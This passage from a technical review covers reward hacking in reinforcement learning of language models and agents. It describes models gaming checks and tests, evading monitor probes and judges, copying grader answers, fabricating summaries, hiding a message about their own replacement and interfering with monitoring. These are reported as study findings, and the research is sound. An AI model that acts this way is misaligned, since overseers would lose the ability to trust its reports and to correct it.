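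The gate also removes the 0.1 that an idle agent received. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt now has an expected reward of 1.6p − 0.6, and stopping at once gives 0. Attempting therefore gives a higher expected reward than stopping when p is above 37.5%, whereas the threshold was 40% before the gate.

When format no longer affects the reward of failed episodes, training starts more slowly, because a model that rarely succeeds gets no reward for learning the syntax. Some other small difference between failed episodes can also decide the update. If one of the four failed repairs used three tool calls instead of five, it would score −0.56 against −0.60, and GRPO would give it an advantage of +1.73. An agent trained on many such groups could learn to skip the diagnosis.

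*Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question patients, uses a negative version of the gate. A factually wrong or unsafe answer receives a large penalty, however well it scores on clarity or empathy. The team also read about 50 high-reward episodes a day and, early in training, found replies that repeated sympathetic phrases and contained little information. The penalty alone would not stop such replies, because they can still be accurate.

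### Repricing inaction

A developer can discourage idleness by penalizing it or by reducing the penalty for failed attempts. The table shows both changes for the server agent, with five tool calls per attempt.

| Reward | Value of an attempt | Value of stopping | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5p − 0.5 | +0.10 | 40% |
| Format credit gated | 1.6p − 0.6 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Gated, stopping costs 0.3 | 1.6p − 0.6 | −0.30 | 19% |
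| Gated, stopping costs 0.6 | 1.6p − 0.6 | −0.60 | 0% |
| Gated, no penalty for a wrong fix | 1.1p − 0.1 | 0 | 9% |

Under GRPO, a moderate penalty for stopping discourages it less than these figures suggest. Suppose a group has one immediate stop and three attempts, and the penalty is 0.3. If all three attempts fail, the stop still has the best score in the group, and its advantage is +1.73, the same as with no penalty. Averaged over the group's possible outcomes, the stop's advantage stays positive until the success rate reaches about 38%, twice the 19% in the table. Omitting the division by the standard deviation brings the threshold back to 19%.

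A penalty of more than 0.6 for stopping reverses the order, but then any wrong fix earns more than stopping, even if the agent is tampering with a server it does not understand. Removing the penalty for wrong fixes has a worse side effect, because the reward then favours blind guessing over diagnosis. A guess made without any tool calls that works 2% of the time has an expected reward of +0.022, compared with only +0.01 for a careful attempt that works 10% of the time.

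A more selective penalty would avoid some of this. A designer who plants the faults knows which ones the agent can repair, and can penalize stopping on those while rewarding it on faults that have no fix. This requires a label for every task, and the agent must be able to tell the two kinds of fault apart. The abstention and tool-use methods described earlier address the same problem in other ways.

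### Shaping rewards that cancel

Gating leaves a struggling agent with little to learn from, so designers often want to give credit for progress as well. Potential-based shaping does this without paying the agent for going round in circles. The designer assigns each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the agent is to finishing. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

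F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general theorem in 1999.

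Suppose γ = 1 and the server agent's potential rises from 0 to 0.3 when it locates the fault. The agent earns 0.3 then and loses 0.3 when the episode ends. If the designer forgot the final deduction, the agent could locate the fault with five calls, stop without repairing it and keep 0.2.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is a fixed function of the state, the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return, and the final potential is zero or at least the same for every ending. The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

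In the simplest form of GRPO, proper shaping has no effect. All episodes in a group start from the same state, so with γ = 1 they all receive the same total shaping reward, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. Shaping can help only if the training code assigns credit to each step separately. Dividing by the standard deviation can then magnify small differences between steps, as it did in the Dark Room runs.

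### Penalising a gap that the designer knows

Osei used potential-based shaping to help the cleaning agent find its way around the room, and added a separate penalty to close the shortcut. The penalty is 1 each time the agent covers dirt with a rug, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The training reward is the change in the sensor reading plus the shaping term, minus twice the penalty. Covering a patch therefore loses a point overall instead of gaining one. The agent never receives the count of patches it has disposed of.

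This cost measures the gap between sensor and goal exactly:

gain on the sensor = patches disposed of + cost

Every patch that the agent removes from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's possession, and the identity holds in each case. It also guarantees that if the environment ended every episode before the cost exceeded K, the agent would dispose of at least its sensor gain minus K patches. Osei did not train an agent under such a limit. An agent could also satisfy the limit by standing still, with no gain and no cost.

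With the penalty, the agent stopped covering dirt and disposed of two of the four patches, up from none. The original and penalized agents both finished with a sensor reading of 23. Osei describes the repaired policy as free of abandonment, but its recorded cost was 1 and it covered nothing, so by the study's definition it was still carrying a patch at the end. The original agent's figures also appear to contain an error, because both agents reached 23 in the same room but their listed gains are 2 and 3.

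The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back toward the original level. Osei reports no run that used the demonstrations without the penalty. The result covers one small network in one fixed room, and few designers of language-model tasks could list the ways to cheat as completely as was possible there.

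Osei also fixed the size of the penalty in advance. *IR³* (2026) proposes adjusting it while a language model trains. The method estimates how much of the model's reward comes from hacking, then raises the penalty when that amount is above a ceiling and lowers it when it is below.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation in a coding task

The most extensive comparison of repairs to the training step comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) and an earlier round of their experiments with fewer seeds. They trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that met a basic format requirement. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a response could replace that function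 by defining one with the same name. Wong and colleagues count a response as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In the first round, which used three seeds per setting, the model discovered the loophole in every unprotected run after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of evaluation responses. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

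The researchers tried three remedies. The first was a penalty that subtracted 3 points from the reward for any response a monitor flagged. The second, screening, dropped flagged responses from the update. For both, the monitor was the true label, a probe or a language-model judge. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the prompt used during training encouraged the hack or presented it as acceptable. The researchers hoped the model would associate hacking with that instruction and stop when the instruction was removed.

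| First round, three seeds | Hacking | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, true labels | About 0% | Above training without the loophole |
| Screening, true labels | 0.9% | Above training without the loophole |
| Penalty, probe | 0% | Better than with the judge |
| Screening, probe | One run of three hacked | Better than with the judge |
| Penalty, judge | No run above 20% | Clearly reduced |
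| Screening, judge | Two runs of three hacked | Clearly reduced |
| Inoculation | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Lowest with the most protective prompt |

At equal monitor accuracy, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties, but reward hacking occurred in more runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference version that adds a medical task, presents such interventions as a viable way to control reward hacking but notes how much results vary between runs.

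A simple calculation shows why a fairly accurate monitor may not be enough. Suppose the monitor is right with probability a, makes its errors at random and triggers a penalty of P. A hack is worth 3.5 − aP on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 0.5 + 3p − (1 − a)P. Honest work pays better when

p > 1 − (2a − 1)P/3

With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is 90% accurate, honesty earns more reward on average than hacking only if the model solves more than 20% of its problems. At 70% accuracy, the model must solve more than 60%. In the first round, one of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor learned to hack. Raising the penalty to 4 would make honesty earn more than hacking at any success rate, but it would also increase the punishment for honest responses that the monitor flags by mistake.

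### What ten seeds changed

The second round used ten seeds and 400 training steps instead of 200. Most runs with an ordinary probe or judge penalty now learned to hack. Screening with perfect labels also failed in four of the ten runs. Perfect screening removes every successful hack, but it keeps responses that replace the tests and also solve the problem, so training can still reinforce replacing the tests.

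If 40% of such runs fail, three seeds would all succeed about 22% of the time, so luck may explain the better result in the first round. The longer training may also have contributed. The probes and judges also changed between rounds. Wong and colleagues trained the first probe on examples of this particular hack, but trained the standard probe in the second round on general examples of deception. When they again trained a probe on the specific hack, it suppressed hacking. The first judge's instructions listed ways to cheat on coding tests, while the second judge's described reward hacking only in general terms. The two rounds therefore do not isolate the effect of adding seeds.

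The real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy whose errors were random. A model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. With the judge, the model's responses drifted toward presenting hacks in ways the judge tended to misclassify. With the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors, and later its internal activations changed so that hacks scored lower. Some of the evasion also worked on judges not used in training. On the same responses, accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three other judges.

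One reader who ran follow-up experiments doubts that the model learned to fool the probe specifically. Activations also shifted in runs without a probe, and imitation training on hacking responses produced a shift of about the same size. In this reader's view, learning to hack changes how the model represents hacking in general, and the probe loses accuracy as a side effect.

Stronger penalties reduced hacking but sometimes taught the model to do nothing useful. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Many of these answers were trivial programs that did not attempt the problem, and others were empty or filled with blank space. When the monitor flags most failed attempts, an empty answer scores zero, which is better than the negative score for a flagged answer. The slide-making agent reviewed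 an empty presentation for the same reason. Across the whole study, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, two of them from a different cause.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, hacking emerged in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and about 70 steps later on average. A plausible reason is that GRPO gives a lone hack in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9 if every other response fails, but only 1 if seven others are honest successes. Continuing the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

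Outside attempts to repeat the basic result have had mixed success. One reader reported that the environment worked, but that run took some of its early training data from a model that already hacked. Another ran the published code without any intervention and saw almost no hacking. The researchers offered to look at that run's files, but the public discussion doesn't include a cause. A single run without hacking would not be surprising, because EleutherAI had also found Qwen 3 models slow to learn exploits, but it conflicts with the finding that every run without an intervention hacked.

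*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu, 2026) applies the penalty later in the same training step, using signals from the model's internal representations to modify the advantage. In tests where models could rewrite the code that evaluated them, this method suppressed hacking more reliably than steering the model's activations while it generated text.

### Removing the shortcut from earlier training data

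Some models learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when trained on this task with reinforcement learning alone. In another run, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. After the same reinforcement learning, the model cheated in more than 96% of its responses in the final evaluation.

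Four repairs each brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed greatly. A strict instruction not to alter the tests reduced correct solutions to zero, and a milder one left them near 40%. Inoculation prompting suppressed correct solutions early on, and they recovered only partly. With penalties, correct solutions recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples before imitation worked best, with cheating near zero throughout and correct solutions at about 78%.

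The penalties were partial, so a successful cheat still earned 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points, while a failure earned nothing. In a group without an honest solution, GRPO would give the cheat the same positive advantage at all three levels, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the difference. The penalty can discourage cheating only in groups that contain an honest solution. It probably worked here because the model could solve most of the puzzles, and it may be much less effective on tasks that a model almost never solves.

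### What each repair costs

Khalifa and colleagues compare fixes by what the developer has to check. Filtering the data requires a reliable judgement of each example, but only once, before training. A penalty requires a detector that runs on every episode, although in their environment it only has to detect an edited file. Gating on the true result is the most demanding because it requires a correct judgement of every episode.

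| Repair | Main cost or new shortcut | Range of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | Little signal early in training, hasty attempts | Calculation for the server example, one medical system |
| Charging for inaction | Reckless attempts | Calculation for the server example |
| Potential-based shaping | No effect in the simplest GRPO | Proof, under its stated conditions |
| Penalty for a known gap | Needs a full list of the ways to cheat | One fixed room, one small network |
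| Monitor with penalty | Evasion, empty answers, lost performance | Three tasks, one 4-billion-parameter model |
| Monitor with screening | Related habits survive | The same three tasks and model |
| Inoculation prompting | Results vary between runs, lost performance | Two coding environments |
| Filtering earlier data | A reliable check of every example | One training environment |

Much of the evidence on monitors comes from the coding task alone, including the ten-seed comparison of penalties with perfect and imperfect labels and all the collapses into empty answers. In the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues mainly tested improved monitors, which flagged more responses and were combined with easier problems. In a medical chat task that rewarded the model partly for agreeing with the patient, the improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a run without the loophole, with little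 or no loss of accuracy. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge worked well but the improved probe barely helped. An earlier abstract claimed that hacking fell from between 70% and 100% to zero, but the later version concludes that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

The biography task also allows a direct comparison between monitoring a model trained on a faulty reward and correcting the reward. The faulty reward gave detail twice its normal weight, which led the model to invent facts. By the end of training without a monitor, only 11% of its claims were correct. Monitoring with the best judge raised this to 32%, while restoring the normal weight, with no monitor, raised it to 49%.

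## What the shortcuts have in common, and whether the pattern holds for larger models

Doing nothing, collecting format credit and drifting from the starting model call for different repairs. If they share a structure, though, a developer could look for it in a new environment before training begins. The cases so far suggest a claim to test, that a shortcut tends to

- satisfy a condition that the reward checks,
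- need little information about the particular input,
- earn a reward that varies little between episodes, and
- be something the starting model already does fairly often.

### Testing the four properties

| Property | Doing nothing | Collecting format credit | Drift measured by KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies a checked condition | In some environments | Yes | No |
| Needs little information about the input | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
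| Earns a steady reward | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Already likely at the start | Often | Often, if the prompt asks for the format | No |

Format credit fits the pattern best. Inaction fits less well because it sometimes satisfies no reward condition. On tau-bench, an agent that leaves the database unchanged passes the check when no change was needed. But a model that declines a question only scores zero, which is better than a likely penalty.

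KL drift is usually better treated as a possible symptom of a shortcut than as a shortcut itself, because it measures distance from the starting model rather than a behaviour. A large divergence means that the starting model rarely produced the new outputs. The exception is when a faulty KL estimate turns negative and adds to the reward.

Shortcuts that don't depend on the input are easy to repeat because the same habit works on every task. But some shortcuts do depend on it. To flatter a user, a model has to infer what the user believes, and to hardcode expected outputs, a program needs the outputs for that particular problem. In one of the environments with deliberate loopholes described earlier, models learned to refuse harmful requests only when the requests resembled a test. Behavior that is the same on every task also isn't necessarily gaming. For example, always running the tests before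 submitting code is a good habit for an agent.

Training can reinforce a shortcut that earns a steady reward, even when an honest attempt earns more on average. Suppose an attempt earns 10 points if it succeeds, which happens 30% of the time, and −1 if it fails, for an average of 2.3. Stopping always earns 0. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better episode an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in reward. When one episode stops and the other makes an attempt, stopping earns the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4. With one stop in a group of four, its average advantage is still about +0.19. In a group of eight, it is about −0.20, so training favours the attempt.

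Wang and colleagues, who traced template collapse to prompts with little variation in reward, also tested a way to filter out such prompts. At each step, the filter ranks prompts by the variance of their episodes' rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total. It improved task success and strengthened the link between reasoning and input in tasks that included planning, mathematics and web navigation. Wang and colleagues argue for the filter on the grounds that the task gradient cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. This bound assumes that the code does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. GRPO usually does, which can magnify trivial differences in reward on prompts with little variation. This is another reason to drop those prompts.

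The shortcut can be very rare in the starting model, as early hacks were in Wong and colleagues' coding task, but EleutherAI's slow results with Qwen 3 suggest that the model has to produce it sometimes. Khalifa and colleagues' model also needed examples of cheating to imitate first, and they report that the cheating then carried over to unseen domains.

These checks are consistent with a narrower claim, that a shortcut spreads when the model samples it and it outscores the other episodes in its group more reliably than an honest attempt does. A shortcut spreads more easily if it ignores the input or earns a steady reward, but neither property is necessary.

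### What makes a reward hackable

The narrower claim concerns what training does. Whether a written reward leaves any room for gaming is a separate, mathematical question, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it the first formal treatment. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under the written reward, and J₂(π) its average under the true one. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

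J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the written reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is truly worth 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is truly worth less. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

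This guarantee fails when the robot can make random choices. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the written reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time scores 0.9. Their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the written reward ranks the worse robot higher.

The main theorem generalises this result. It covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that fills a region of the space of possible policies, however small. On such a set, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum,

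J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Two weighted sums with different weights will disagree about some small change in F, unless their weights amount to the same ranking. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help, since these also fill a region.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This is of limited help to the designer of a training run, even if the run counts as a finite set because it produces one policy per update and then stops. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer has written it, and the designer cannot know in advance which policies the run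 will produce.

The main theorem does not transfer exactly to language models either. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to respond to, so the policies it can represent do not fill a region in the sense the theorem requires. A reward can still easily meet the definition of hackable. While the invented server agent succeeds only 10% of the time, it earns more reward by always stopping than by attempting every repair. If the true goal is the number of faults repaired, those two policies make the reward hackable.

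Hackability does not predict that a run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking" and say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a disagreement even if training would never reach the policies involved. In their example, an agent solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on human values, but this is no reason to worry about the reward.

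*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. The written reward must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the written reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

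The choice of definition affects which earlier cases count. The slide-making agent clearly got worse during training, because it stopped completing presentations. The Boat Race models began near the bottom of the hidden scale and ended around 0, so they probably did not get worse. They learned a shortcut instead of a much better solution, and the later definition would exclude their case.

### Larger models in small worlds

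Çağatan and Zhao also tested large released models in their text gridworlds, without training them there. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a short path to the goal only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score is lower if the agent behaves differently when the supervisor is away. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 25.8 and 12.3. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth in the same loop as the small trained models, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

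Some of these gaps may reflect misunderstanding, because the prompts did not explain the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A good score can also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on a test of whether an agent avoids being switched off, but it walked into the off-switch because it mistook it for an item to collect.

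In the training experiments, larger models did better on Absent Supervisor, but a gap remained between their visible and hidden scores. Two of three seeds at 7 billion parameters reached about +25 on the visible score and +10 on the hidden one. At 14 billion, in a run that stopped early, the scores were about +40 and +25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14 billion, although these rounded figures put it at 15 points for both sizes. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Calculating a separate advantage for each step did not help, because the models never sampled the safe path and had nothing to compare the shortcut with.

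Weak agents can also settle for an easy, steady outcome when the reward is correct, as they did in a game called Island Navigation. The agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which they seem to have mistaken for the goal. Dying quickly lost them fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. One seed of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably. Heading for the water resembles inaction, but it is not specification gaming, because the written reward and the intended goal are identical.

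### Released models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight tasks that call for more realistic behaviour. In one, a customer-service agent can withhold a rating link from angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In a third, an email assistant can hide a message recommending its replacement. Two coding tasks include a test that expects a wrong answer, and a data-entry task includes an empty file. The other two tasks are sets of multiple-choice questions.

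The checker for the data-entry task verifies that the agent has submitted an answer for each item in the right format, but not that the answer is true. Large models also exploit this kind of credit for format. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checker's code and invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

The four comparisons described earlier, of models before and after additional reasoning training, used these tasks. The exploit rate rose in all but one of the environments. The average increase was 301% in the coding environments, which the researchers define to include data entry, and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the difference may be due to the models' training, much of which was on code. Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited their tasks more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped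 for three of them.

Telling the models not to use a specific exploit reduced the exploit rate almost to zero in the sales task but by much less in the coding tasks. Developers would usually have to write such instructions before they knew what the exploits were.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline. Each job could be solved honestly, but also offered shortcuts that Thaman describes as typical of existing evaluations. In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. The benchmark scores correctness separately from exploitation, so this episode counted as both correct and exploitative.

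The most relevant comparison for reinforcement learning is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on imitation, used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families.

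The smallest figures may be unreliable. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the reported family rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%. An error of that size would not explain the difference between the two models.

Even so, a comparison of released models is weaker evidence than a controlled training run. V3 and R1-Zero differ in their entire post-training, so the gap could come from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning or its lack of imitation training. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. Each model also comes from a single training run, and the confidence intervals cover the choice of tasks but not how much the result would vary if DeepSeek trained the models again. A controlled experiment would start several runs from the same checkpoint and change only the reward or the loophole.

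Not every product trained with reinforcement learning has a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, they used exploits in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. None of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. This supports the narrower claim above, since making honest work harder made the unchanged shortcut relatively more attractive.

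Thaman also hardened the environments by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while task success was nearly the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Part of the reduction comes from removing opportunities, since a model can't copy answers from a file it can no longer access. The models may be just as ready to exploit the opportunities that remain.

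Exploit rates depend so much on the environment that they are hard to compare across benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks with synthetic data and classified 57.1% of seven frontier agents' runs as reward hacking. Asking the agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and they often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

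### When size helps and when it hurts

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments, with three seeds in each. Another language model simulated users and rewarded answers that would satisfy them. Half of the users were easy to exploit because they wanted approval for something harmful or agreement with their politics. One, an aspiring fashion model, asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model told her to do it.

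The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other users. They calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size, where +1 means larger models always had larger gaps.

| Environment | Correlation with size |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, with the user's vulnerability stated | −0.84 |
| General advice, with vulnerability implied by writing style | +0.81 |
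| Political questions | +0.72 |

To find out why the sign changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice environment step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation, but the result came close to the therapy environment's only after they also stated the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Their explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at detecting a user who wants approval.

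Size alone does not explain the protection in the therapy environment. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as harmful there as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training provides the protection, although instruction training could also contribute. The 11 models differ in family and generation as well as size.

These results count against two of the original four properties. The models learned to treat users differently, which requires information about the input. The exploit was also hard to see at the start of training. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all began the therapy environment with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion model ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models. In 100 samples from each untrained model, the initial gap had no statistically significant correlation with model size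 in any environment. But an average over 100 samples can easily miss a rare behaviour, so the untrained models may have produced the exploit occasionally.

### Memorisable hacks and wider misalignment

Many training experiments use a few exploits that work on every problem, such as exiting before the tests run. A model can memorise these and ignore the task. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an attempt to avoid this when training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. The researchers built coding environments in which different tasks required different hacks, so that a model would have to examine each task. They did not tell the models about the hacks, but ordered the tasks to encourage the models to find them.

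GPT-OSS still found a nearly universal exploit. It replaced the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success. The researchers had expected no single hack to work on all the tasks in that environment, but both models found one. GPT-OSS's exploit had not become its main strategy by the end of training, when the model more often overwrote the tests or read the expected answers. The tendency toward shortcuts that ignore the input is therefore real but limited, at least over a run of this length.

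Hacking transferred only partly to new environments. The trained models hacked more often than the originals on several unfamiliar tests, particularly coding tests and those with an obvious score. But they often tried one idea and stopped, and overlooked exploits that the researchers considered easy. The researchers conclude that training had taught the models a collection of techniques rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

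The researchers found almost no wider misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour unrelated to the training tasks. The models scored about zero on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar conduct, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a strong prohibition on hacking partway through training. Reward fell briefly, then recovered as the model resumed hacking, but results on the misalignment tests did not change. They caution that their training may have been too weak or too concentrated on software to produce wider misalignment. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a few episodes, and they discarded that part of the run.

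In other experiments, hacking did spread into wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at the available hacks, such as exiting early and hardcoding the expected outputs. Over five runs, misalignment rose as the model learned to hack. It appeared in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios, in one of which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not show this rise.

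A prompt that described hacking as acceptable prevented the spread, although the model continued to hack. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same view before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model endorsed the view when questioned, even if challenged. But after it learned to hack, its overall misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than in the five runs without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The documents alone had raised misalignment in the other workplace scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario.

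Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite findings. Jose and Stastny used a different model, told it about the hacks and gave it problems that no honest program could pass. Kimi and GPT-OSS can develop wider misalignment, since both did when the researchers trained them to imitate harmful examples. The variety of hacks is also unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the UK AISI replication, which also trained GPT-OSS models, used only three simple loopholes and found wider misalignment inconsistently.
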